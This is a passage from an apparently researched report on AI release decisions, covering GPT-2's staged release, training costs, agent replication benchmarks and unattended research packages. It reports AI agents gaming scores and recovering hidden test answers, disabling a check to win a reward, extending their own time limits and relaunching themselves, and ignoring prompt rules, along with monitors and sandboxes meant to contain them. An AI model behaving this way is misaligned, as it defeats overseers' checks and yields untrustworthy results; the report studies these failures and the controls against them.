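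Crootof (2019), a law professor, defended restraint without assuming that GPT-2 was dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, she argued that the field should agree beforehand on how to decide whether to withhold research. She conceded that a company could exaggerate a risk as a pretext for keeping commercial secrets, and proposed that it say publicly what its system can do and why it is withholding it, so that others can criticise weak reasons. She also wanted researchers to consider accidents as well as misuse, whether anyone could reverse the harm, whether there would be time to prepare, and what benefits would be lost through secrecy. Crootof saw that waiting is favoured because a laboratory can always publish later but can never take a release back, and warned that researchers who applied this principle strictly would hold back useful work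 too.

Crootof also credited OpenAI with limiting the advantage that secrecy gives large institutions, because it shared the bigger models with partners. Zellers's experience suggests that it shared them too narrowly to limit that advantage much.

She left open who should weigh the risks, and Salesforce's release shows why that matters. Salesforce wrote that it had sought review from the Partnership on AI, whose experts, it said, drew on values from across society. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions without consulting its many company and non-profit members or recommending release. Salesforce's researchers answered the questions privately and told him that their answers were confidential. Companies can evidently use a pretext to justify publishing as well as secrecy.

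EFF had warned that large companies might start to think withholding was acceptable, and to some extent they did. By early 2020, Google had withheld the weights of a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Microsoft had withheld the weights of a language model with 17 billion. Google mentioned safety and bias, and an OpenAI employee attributed Microsoft's decision to worries about generated text. These decisions could count as progress towards OpenAI's second aim or as the damage EFF had predicted.

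### What a GPT-2 costs now

Karpathy, who wrote the autoresearch package for overnight experiments, has repeatedly trained models about as capable as GPT-2 and published the recipes. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), he puts the cost of OpenAI's original run at $43,000, based on 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 per TPU-hour. He took these numbers from a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face description of the model, not from OpenAI.

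| Date | Project and hardware | Hours | Cost | What "GPT-2 level" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | $43,000 | The original model |
| July 2024 | llm.c, 8 H100 chips | 24 | $672 | A model of the same size |
| October 2025 | nanochat, 8 H100 chips | 12 | About $290 | Slightly better than GPT-2 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, 8 H100 chips | 3.04 | $73 | A higher score on 22 tests |
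| March 2026 | nanochat, 8 H100 chips | 1.65 | About $40 | A higher score on 22 tests |

The projects set different standards. Karpathy's llm.c is a program for training language models, written in the low-level languages C and CUDA. He used it to reproduce the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself in a day. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports that the hardware cost $28 an hour. He cautioned that his evaluations were not comprehensive, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024).

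His later project, nanochat, is a complete small chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code. When it came out, Willison reported that twelve hours of training produced a model slightly better than GPT-2 (*nanochat*, 2025). The project's public *Leaderboard* now ranks entries by how long they take on eight H100s to beat GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests. Models of any size or design can qualify.

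CORE includes tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. It does not measure how convincingly a model writes fake news, which was OpenAI's concern. A $73 model that beats GPT-2 on CORE may be better or worse than GPT-2 at writing propaganda.

The March figure comes from weaker sources. RepoPilot, a machine-written summary of nanochat's code, lists a record of 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026, and the $40 cost assumes that the hardware still rents for $24 an hour. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, a software vendor's guide, gives the same time and adds that AI agents running autoresearch had cut it from 2.02 hours. METR (2026), the group formerly called ARC Evals, also mentions that autoresearch sped up nanochat. The record may have fallen again. CLS (2026), in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, claimed in June that a system at the company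 Recursive had beaten it, but did not give the new time.

From 2019 to January 2026, the cost fell about 600-fold, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Hardware rent fell from $256 an hour to $24, a factor of about 11, and training time fell by a factor of 55. Karpathy credits faster chips and better software, algorithms and training data. He took many of the improvements from another public project, in which people compete to train a small GPT model as fast as they can, and the $73 excludes the cost of the experiments needed to find them.

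The rate at which the training cost fell depends heavily on the starting figure. Salesforce's researchers estimated in 2019 that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, in which case the cost would have fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Starting from Gokaslan's $10,000, it fell about twofold a year. Even at the highest of these rates, falling prices had little to do with how fast the copies appeared. At 2.5-fold a year, the price falls by only about a third in six months, and the people who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 were not paying that price.

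### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the largest GPT-2, which would have been available immediately if OpenAI had published everything in February.

It is less clear whether anyone used the time well. In April 2019 a member of OpenAI's policy team alarmed a colleague by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good release decisions. OpenAI did not announce its research partnerships until May, and most outside researchers could examine only the models it had already made public. In November OpenAI reported that the machine-written disinformation it had feared had not yet appeared on public platforms.

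That finding has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak or too unreliable to help a propagandist, in which case the delay prevented nothing. The warning may have put people on their guard. Or somebody may have misused the model without anyone noticing, since convincing machine-written text is hard to recognise. Telling these apart would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February, which is unknown. Events after November are better evidence of how dangerous the model was, because by then anyone could download it. But the public had also had nine months of warning, so a year without known misuse after November would not show that an immediate release would have been harmless.

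Shevlane found that copies of GPT-3, announced in 2020, were much slower to appear than copies of GPT-2. GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing power to train, and OpenAI had also changed how it shared the model. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved people send it text and receive answers, an arrangement known as structured access. Many researchers could therefore study GPT-3 without rebuilding it, which removed the motive behind Grover and OpenGPT-2. Because the greater computing needs and the wider access came together, it is unclear from this comparison how much of the extra delay each caused.

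## Experiments on AI agents that carry out published instructions

Connor Leahy spent about 200 hours rebuilding GPT-2 in 2019, starting from part of OpenAI's code. An AI agent can now do much of such work, so the number of people a release helps depends partly on how well agents follow instructions and which layers of the release they can do without. Several research groups have tested this by giving agents published studies with varying amounts of the accompanying material.

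None of these experiments measures harm. Their tasks come from ordinary research, such as explaining how image classifiers work, and in most of them an agent succeeds by reproducing the published result. In the formula for added harm, the findings help estimate how many extra people could run an experiment, but not how many of those people would misuse it or how much damage each would do.

### Working from the paper alone

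PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), covers the case where a laboratory releases only prose. Agents have to replicate papers from ICML, a large AI conference, from scratch, and the papers' authors contributed to the marking schemes, according to *NatureBench* (2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used three of the tasks and gave each agent one GPU and ten hours.

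The marking scheme for each paper is a tree that splits the replication into smaller and smaller outcomes, and people set the weight of each outcome by hand. A language model marks the smallest outcomes as pass or fail, and the score is the weighted total of those marks. Suppose a scheme gave half its weight to the code, a quarter to running it and a quarter to matching the results. An agent whose code looked right but crashed would score 50% without replicating anything. Full marking requires running the agent's code, which is expensive, so some researchers use a cheaper version that marks only the code.

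Recent scores on a related test with different tasks have the same ambiguity. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several sciences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available marks on average, the highest of any model, but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. Across all the models, agents earned about 62% of the marks for building a model and for running it, and 43% for validating the results. Scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. One model, Fable, refused some of the tasks. Such refusals depend on the company that supplies the agent, whatever the original researchers release.

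The risk of misuse depends partly on whether a person could finish what the agent leaves undone. Thareja and colleagues paired Anthropic's Claude with a researcher who approved a written plan before the agent wrote any code and reviewed all its output. The agent ran on FABRIC, a research network that lends out computers. The original conclusion held up both in an internet-traffic study that the agent rebuilt from the PDF and in another with much better public code and data. They checked whether the new data supported each conclusion, which is an easier test to pass than matching every number. They estimate that the agent cut the work by a factor of four to six.

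A laboratory would struggle to predict which of its papers an agent and a supervisor could rebuild from the text. In *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026), language models judged from a paper's text whether others could rebuild the work, and were right 61% of the time.

### Withholding part of the code

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tested partial release with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They took four papers that other researchers had already replicated and picked out 85 functions, blocks of code averaging 26 lines, without which the experiments fail. They deleted one to five functions at a time. The agent received the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiment in a sandbox and report the results.

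An attempt passed only if every result came within 5% of what the original code produced. Each agent had two gaming-grade GPUs, 30 minutes, 50 actions and $1 to spend on its language model.

The last column of the table is this report's own calculation. It gives the expected success rate with two functions missing if they were independent challenges, each as hard as a single missing function.

| Model | One function removed | Two removed | Two removed, if independent |
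|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Most models almost never succeeded when five functions were missing. On these numbers, withholding about 50 lines of code would have made at least nine out of ten attempts fail, while leaving most of the code open to inspection. That looks like a very good tradeoff for a laboratory worried about misuse.

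Withholding a few functions works while agents are mediocre programmers but stops working soon after they improve, because most of the drop in success comes from multiplying a modest per-function success rate by itself. An agent that handled each missing function correctly 95% of the time would get all five right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 99% per function, it would rebuild all 23 of the functions that Kim and colleagues took from one of the papers about 79% of the time.

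The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to what newer models can do. It cites a benchmark of machine-learning competitions on which the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. Current agents would probably do much better on AutoExperiment too.

Someone copying a published experiment would also have its results, which Kim and colleagues removed from the papers to prevent the agents from cheating. With five attempts at each task, GPT-4o produced at least one correct answer 48% of the time, up from 35%, but someone would still have to identify the correct one. A person with the published results can keep trying until the numbers match, which is cheap at up to $1 per attempt.

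The agents also relied on trial and error within each attempt. Their first version of the code crashed 69% of the time, and many recovered by reading the error and trying again. When Kim and colleagues made GPT-4o follow a fixed series of steps instead, its success rate fell from 35.3% to 8.3%. Each retry requires running at least part of the experiment, which took minutes here. In a compute-heavy experiment, trial and error could be the largest expense, unless the agent can find its mistakes on a smaller version first.

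The choice of what to withhold also matters. With one function missing, GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), often because it could infer the function from the surrounding code. With four missing and no paper, it failed every time. A laboratory that removes a single sensitive function may therefore leave plenty of clues to it in the remaining code. But Kim and colleagues chose the combinations of missing functions at random, and a laboratory could pick the functions that are hardest to guess.

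### Releasing the code with poor directions

Many research teams release all their code but give poor instructions for running it. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can run such code anyway, using 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, each at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a short introductory file, but no ready-made software environment or script for running the experiment.

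In 2024, the benchmark's own agent solved 60% of tasks at the easiest level. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% of 45 tasks at the hardest level, for $73 in total. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the hard tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as files that already contained the answer. They corrected or replaced these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in the new set.

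This is good evidence that missing directions no longer stop the best agents when the code works, but weaker evidence about code that doesn't work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench favours projects that are already reproducible, because it takes its papers from a website that hosts runnable research code. The harness also makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 51% in the benchmark's own.

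Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced results from 20 papers with or without an agent. The agent more than halved the time they took, and the true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished. However, all the participants had the same kind of published material, so the experiment doesn't measure how much instructions help someone who already has an agent, which is the disputed quantity in a release decision.

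*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) measured that more directly. The study drew 50 papers at random from highly rated ICML papers with public code and kept 36, which contained 1,029 individual results from 387 experiments. For each paper, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 prepared a package of repaired code, software setup instructions, scripts to launch each experiment, and a guide explaining every choice. New agents then received the paper with either the original code or the package. They had eight H100 chips and up to 24 hours per paper.

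Five people first reproduced each result separately, with help from coding agents, to set the standard for success. An agent's number had to fall within a range around theirs, wide enough to contain 95% of honest repeats. For example, if the five results averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent needed a number between about 78.5 and 81.5. A score better than that range counted as a failure, because the aim was to repeat the experiment. A second AI agent then checked that the first had measured what it reported.

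| Model | Success, original code | Success, package | API cost, original code | API cost, package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | $392 | $326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | $3,165 | $2,512 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | $1,726 | $1,317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | $3,480 | $2,865 |

On average, packaging raised the success rate from 76.4% to 92.6% and cut spending on the agents' language models by 19.7%. The costs in the table cover all 36 papers and exclude GPUs. With the package, the cheapest model did about as well as the strongest model did without it, for less than a tenth of the price, though this comparison is rough because the models ran in different harnesses. Good packaging most helps people with weak or cheap agents, whether they want to check a result or misuse it.

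Withholding the package would do little to stop capable people from copying the work. Opus 5 reached 89% with the original code alone. It also built the packages without human help, for about $140 per paper in API fees, so anyone with the code and the necessary chips can have an agent write the missing instructions. People with little money are the most likely to give up, including many of the researchers who would have checked the work.

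Leaving out a single layer achieves even less. Wang and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 5 on 12 of the papers, where it succeeded 93.0% of the time with the full package. Removing the repairs to the code lowered success by 5.2 percentage points, removing the software setup lowered it by 4.5, and removing the guide or the launch scripts had a smaller effect. The remaining layers partly made up for the missing one. Wang and colleagues also gave agents the working files and logs from an earlier agent's run with the original code, minus the results. This raised success from 73.9% to 81.2%, so even untidy logs can help someone copy an experiment.

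The experiment also adds evidence that good instructions help safeguard science. In one paper's original code, a faulty program gave all 10,000 test images the same label. An agent using that code measured an error of 8.898 where the paper reported 2.303, and someone could easily have concluded that the paper was wrong. With the package, the agent measured 2.288.

Poor instructions produced false confirmations too. In the first round, 869 of Gemini's results with the original code matched the reference range, but the checking agent rejected 173 of them because Gemini had copied, altered or substituted the measurement. With the package, the checking agent rejected 6 of 938. Another agent timed a training run at 32.5 seconds and reported 206. The checking agent also missed 8 of 39 invalid results in a sample that people reviewed. A reader who lets an agent repeat a badly documented experiment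 and looks only at the final number may therefore believe the experiment was replicated when it was not.

### Research questions without a recipe

All these tests start from an answer that somebody has already found. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave an agent only the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data.

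The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 for its language model, credit for renting GPUs and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did the engineering with almost no help, though people had to fix one fault in the harness. The agents searched the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

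The resulting papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with ideas much like the original authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, the agents added caveats and kept going. Both spent less than half of their language-model budget. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

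The contrast with the high success rates in ReproBridge suggests that published instructions now help an agent most by telling it what to do. Agents can do much of the programming themselves, but they are worse at choosing which experiments are worth running and recognising when an idea has failed. If so, a laboratory worried about misuse would reduce the risk more by withholding the finding that a method works than by publishing the finding without the code.

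The comparison has weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and some of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The study also required original work of conference quality, while someone who wants to misuse a method needs only something that works. The result may not extend to problems with a numerical score. The agents in Anthropic's study found useful methods for such a problem by themselves, so keeping a recipe secret there would delay a copier less.

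As the days passed in the long runs, the agents also increasingly ignored explicit rules in their prompts about how long to explore, when to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. These lapses were small, but agents could also come to ignore a prompt's rule against contacting outside computers if the harness did not enforce it.

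### From small experiments to expensive ones

These tests largely leave out the most compute-heavy experiments. PaperBench agents get one GPU. Wang and colleagues dropped four of their 50 papers because the experiments needed too much computing power, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the original training runs used far more GPU time than the agents had.

The difference in success rates should matter more as training costs rise. Suppose a training run costs $1 million, every failure uses up the whole run, and agents succeed as often as they did in ReproBridge. A copier would need an average of 1.31 runs with the original code (1 ÷ 0.764) and 1.08 with the package, so the package would save about $230,000. The saving in API fees would hardly matter at that scale. The $230,000 is an upper estimate, because a careful copier would stop a failing run early and would test the process on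 a smaller run first.

How well rehearsals work therefore matters, and a little evidence suggests they can be reliable. Kim and colleagues shortened some of their experiments, for example by training a model for fewer steps. They compared the short and full versions on 92 attempts, and about 96% of the attempts that passed the short version also passed the full one. But they were checking whether code was correct, on experiments that needed little compute even at full length.

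Thareja and colleagues repeated a study of software that simulates molecules. The original used up to ten GPUs and as many as 32 million atoms. They used ordinary processors and 125 times fewer atoms, and concluded that the main findings about how the software speeds up on more hardware still held, although a cluster without GPUs can't directly test claims about GPU software. Two of their four simulations stopped getting much faster once the work spread across several machines. A test on one machine would have missed this limit, and someone who tests a large training run that way could discover a similar problem only after paying for the full cluster.

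## Published packages for unattended AI research and how their runs went

AutoExperiment and ReproBridge gave agents a result that somebody had already obtained, whereas a package for unattended research gives an agent only a score to improve. Anyone who downloads such a package can start it and leave it running overnight. Five packages released between 2024 and 2026 differ widely in what a run costs, what limits come with the code and what went wrong when people used them.

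### The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist in August 2024. In each cycle, a language model proposes an idea, changes a small starting program to test it, runs the experiments, writes a paper about them and reviews the paper. Sakana estimated the cost at about $15 per paper, which was low because the experiments were tiny. It released the code and recommended running it in a sandbox with restricted internet access.

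Sakana's own runs had shown why users would need safeguards. In one run, the system changed its experiment code so that the program kept relaunching itself endlessly. In another, the experiments hit their time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. Both were possible because the system could edit code that controlled its own run.

A second version, released in 2025, no longer needed human-written starting programs. Reviewers at a conference workshop scored one of its three papers high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew the paper, as agreed with the organisers. *Nature* has since published an account of the AI Scientist, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Alpha Auto Research* (2026).

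In May 2025 Sakana and researchers at the University of British Columbia presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Each cycle picks an agent from an archive, has it modify itself, tests the new version on programming problems and archives it if it still works. Over 80 cycles, the best version's score on a standard test of fixing real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. Such a run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in model fees. The developers released the code with a warning that it executes untrusted, model-written code. They ran their own experiments in a sandbox with time limits.

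The developers also reported a case of reward hacking. They had scored agents on whether they stopped falsely claiming to have used their tools, and one version got a perfect score by disabling the check without ending the false claims. The developers could find out how this happened because they had kept every version of the agent.

HyperAgents, a 2026 prototype that also changes its behaviour over many generations, gives stricter advice, telling users never to bypass the container that isolates its programs and preferably to run it on a separate machine.

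### Autoresearch

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, built a much simpler loop around a cut-down version of nanochat. His package has three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the training data and contains the code that scores each model. Nobody is supposed to change it during a run.
- `train.py`, about 630 lines long, contains the small language model and its training loop. The agent can change anything in it.
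- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, in ordinary English. The user edits this file and leaves the code alone.

The agent changes `train.py`, trains a model for five minutes and checks its score on text that the model did not train on. The score is in bits per byte, which measures how many bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better:

bits per byte = total prediction loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

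The formula counts bytes instead of the model's own word fragments, so the agent can compare models with different vocabularies. If the score improves, the agent saves the change in Git, a tool that records versions of code. Otherwise it restores the previous version. Verdent, a software vendor, points out in its guide to the package that the agent can therefore never keep a change that worsens the score at first but would lead to a larger gain later.

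Each experiment is limited to five minutes, which allows about 12 an hour and 100 a night, but the loop as a whole has no comparable limit. Verdent quotes an instruction in `program.md` not to pause and ask whether to continue, because "the human might be asleep", and to keep working until somebody stops the agent manually. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports an analyst's praise for the file's stopping criteria, but the passage Verdent quotes leaves the decision to stop with the user.

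Karpathy released the package under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and change it. His introduction has no safety warning and doesn't mention a sandbox. It advises users to start a coding agent in the project folder and "disable all permissions". He presumably meant the agent's requests for permission, since an agent that couldn't edit files or run programs would be useless here. An agent set up this way can do anything the user's account can do on the machine, and Karpathy told critics that his agent had internet access. Verdent reports that people had made about 9,600 copies of the project on GitHub by early April.

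The package's other limits are also mostly written instructions. Verdent describes `prepare.py` as read-only, but the only protection it mentions is an instruction not to modify the file. The five-minute limit is also set in `prepare.py`, but the training loop that has to stop at that limit is in the file the agent rewrites. An agent could therefore exceed the limit by accident or try to extend it, as the AI Scientist did. A user can fix much of this by running the package in a container, locking `prepare.py` and having a separate program stop any experiment that runs too long. But the package's appeal is that it works without such preparation, so many users probably skip it.

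An agent may also ignore an instruction that its user wants it to follow. Verdent reports that OpenAI's Codex did not work well with the package because it did not follow the instruction never to stop.

#### What the runs found

VentureBeat reports that Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte (2.8%). Another of his runs kept 15 of 83 changes, according to Garry's List. He then left an agent working on a somewhat larger model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 improvements, which also worked on bigger models. Together they cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

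Running 700 five-minute experiments on one GPU would take 58 hours, so some probably crashed early or he used more than one GPU. Even 58 hours would cost only about $117 at the $2 an hour that SkyPilot quotes, plus the fees for the agent's model.

One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the test text. If 700 changes were all useless but chance made 1% of them look helpful, an agent would still keep seven. Karpathy's improvements passed a harder test, in which he measured how long a larger model took to reach GPT-2's level on CORE, the combination of 22 tests. A user who looks only at the overnight score doesn't have this second check.

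Other critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, methods that companies have long used to search automatically for better model designs and settings. If so, publishing autoresearch gave companies little new. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He also predicted that every leading laboratory would build something similar at larger scale, and called the remaining difficulties "just engineering". If he is right, the release would do little to speed up those laboratories and would mainly help people who lack their engineers.

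People took up autoresearch quickly. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, who runs the shopping-software company Shopify, left it running overnight on a model trained on company data and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments. Within days of the release, on the night of 8 March, 35 agents on a network run by Hyperspace AI carried out 333 experiments without supervision, some of them on laptops. VentureBeat reports that when one agent found a better way to set a model's starting values, 23 others adopted it within hours. The network could spread a faulty or malicious change just as fast unless each participant's machine tests incoming changes in isolation.

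#### What went wrong

Many experiments fail. VentureBeat mentions a user with a Mac Mini (a small desktop computer) whose agent ran 35 experiments overnight, 26 of which failed or crashed.

A fault in an apparently successful run is harder to notice. One user described such a run for O'Reilly, a technical publisher. The agent ran 40 experiments on a rented GPU, of which nine produced changes it kept, 28 produced changes it discarded, and three crashed. It improved the score by 5.9% and cut the memory needed from 44 to 17 gigabytes. The user started reading the logs after experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping.

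A linter, a program that automatically tidies code, was running on the rented machine and changed one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved `train.py`. The agent recorded 0.5, but the model trained with 0.3. The agent missed the change rather than hiding it, because it looked at the differences between saved versions and never checked the file as it stood when training began. It kept proposing ideas because the experiments still produced plausible numbers.

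The user estimated the loss at roughly four hours of computing time. That seems high, since training for all 40 experiments should have taken only three hours and 20 minutes, so the estimate must include the time between experiments. At $2 an hour, the loss comes to about $8. The larger problem is that anyone who followed the recipe in the agent's log would have used a learning rate that had not produced the reported results. The user planned to check the file before every future experiment, which takes three lines of code.

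The same user had earlier used agents to repair 15 sets of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agents rewrote 13 of them and made three worse. In one case, an agent removed a step that required Claude to ask the user a question, because the instructions gave no reason for it. People who publish limits written in prose should include the reasons for them, especially if other agents will adapt the instructions.

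### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic's April 2026 study had a far larger budget than autoresearch and kept the scoring out of the agents' reach. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered":

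gap recovered = (accuracy with the weak model's labels − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

Wen and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents and gave each one a different but vague starting direction. When none of the agents had a starting direction, they soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt their results, because it made them run full experiments before doing a small test of whether an idea made sense.

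The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including training and model fees. They recovered 97% of the gap on a set of chat examples. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning four known methods.

The agents had 800 hours of working time, or about 33 full days, while two people working for seven days had at most 14. The agents could also submit as many predictions for scoring as they wanted, so over hundreds of hours they could adapt their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like practice material.

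The two best methods recovered less of the gap when Anthropic applied them to mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not worked on. The best recovered 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, well below the agents' best result. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the best method would do at that scale.

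#### What a copier gets

Anthropic's package of code, data and prompts has the same MIT licence as autoresearch. Two machine-written summaries of its instructions, SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research* and *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* (2026), describe three ways to run the agent:

| Mode | What separates the agent from the rest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program on the user's computer | Too little; the agent may see the correct labels |
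| Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers | The agent gets only the data folder and a read-only copy of stored results |
| Rented computers from the company RunPod | Agents run on cloud machines, with scoring on a separate server |

The package also has a web dashboard where users can start experiments, follow them and compare scores. The warning about the first mode is about cheating, since an agent that can see the labels can produce a worthless result. An agent that runs as an ordinary program can usually also read and change the user's other files, which is another reason to avoid that mode. Neither summary mentions restricting the container's internet access. Users of the cloud mode must supply keys to their RunPod and storage accounts. The software automatically starts machines and retries after errors, so a fault could run up a bill unless the user sets a spending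 limit.

So the release includes better isolation than autoresearch, but the quickest way to start doesn't use it.

#### How the agents gamed the score

On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents found ways to get answers without learning anything from the weak model. Some exploited patterns in the data, and others worked out directly whether code was correct. Wen and colleagues reserved these tasks for later tests because agents could game them in so many ways. On the chat task, which was harder to game, agents recovered some hidden test answers and also selected models that had scored well by luck.

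Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, but when Wen and colleagues blocked one form of cheating, the agents found others. A limit on submissions would have helped only if it were as strict as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway.

Nothing escaped the experiment, and the cheating harmed nobody outside the team. The danger for someone who repeats the study is mistaking a high score for a discovery. Anthropic recommends testing the ideas on unseen data, which they can do without knowing how an agent might cheat.

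### Ten safety problems and a monitor

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second study with more controls, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In it, agents trained small open-weight models to behave better in ten respects, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong).

Four agents first survey earlier research on one of the ten problems. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then search for a solution in parallel. In each cycle, an agent chooses a method, describes it in a short paper, gets its code approved and trains a model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scores the model and shares the result with all five agents. The search ends after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores stop rising, so the user doesn't have to stop it.

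For each test, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the new model has covered:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes poor results on any one test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no improvement on one test gets zero overall.

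Chen and colleagues estimate that the agents' model cost roughly $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost up to $960. The study produced 1,601 methods, so at half an hour each, training took about 800 GPU-hours. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid for each of nanochat's slightly older chips, that would be $2,400 for all ten problems, or about $240 per problem. Someone copying the study could therefore repeat the search on one problem for around $1,200, less than a tenth of the cost of the April run, not counting the literature survey and the scoring of the models.

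#### The controls

A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads each method's code before training. It rejects code that uses test data, copies answers from the research agent or another leading model, or has a larger model write the training data. Another monitor compares the code with the short paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or the paper omits anything a reader would need to repeat the run. The scoring program scores only the exact code that was approved.

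The agents also cannot read the final test's data, which belongs to a separate user account. Autoresearch tells its agent to leave the scoring file alone, whereas here the operating system blocks access even if an agent ignores its instructions. After the run, a second scan checks all the agents' actions and written reasoning for cheating.

Anthropic released the harness so that others could align their own models with it, but the release can't configure their computers. Someone who runs everything from a single account, perhaps because it's easier to set up, loses the protection for the final test even if the code is identical.

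Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search without internet access and detected no loss of performance. Removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and stopping the agents from reading one another's results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. The researchers ran each version only once, so these differences may be partly due to chance. If the result holds, someone who wants tighter limits when replicating the study could give the agents a prepared survey and cut off internet access with little loss of performance.

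#### What the searches produced

On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved on the untrained model in a final test that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The searches closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers.

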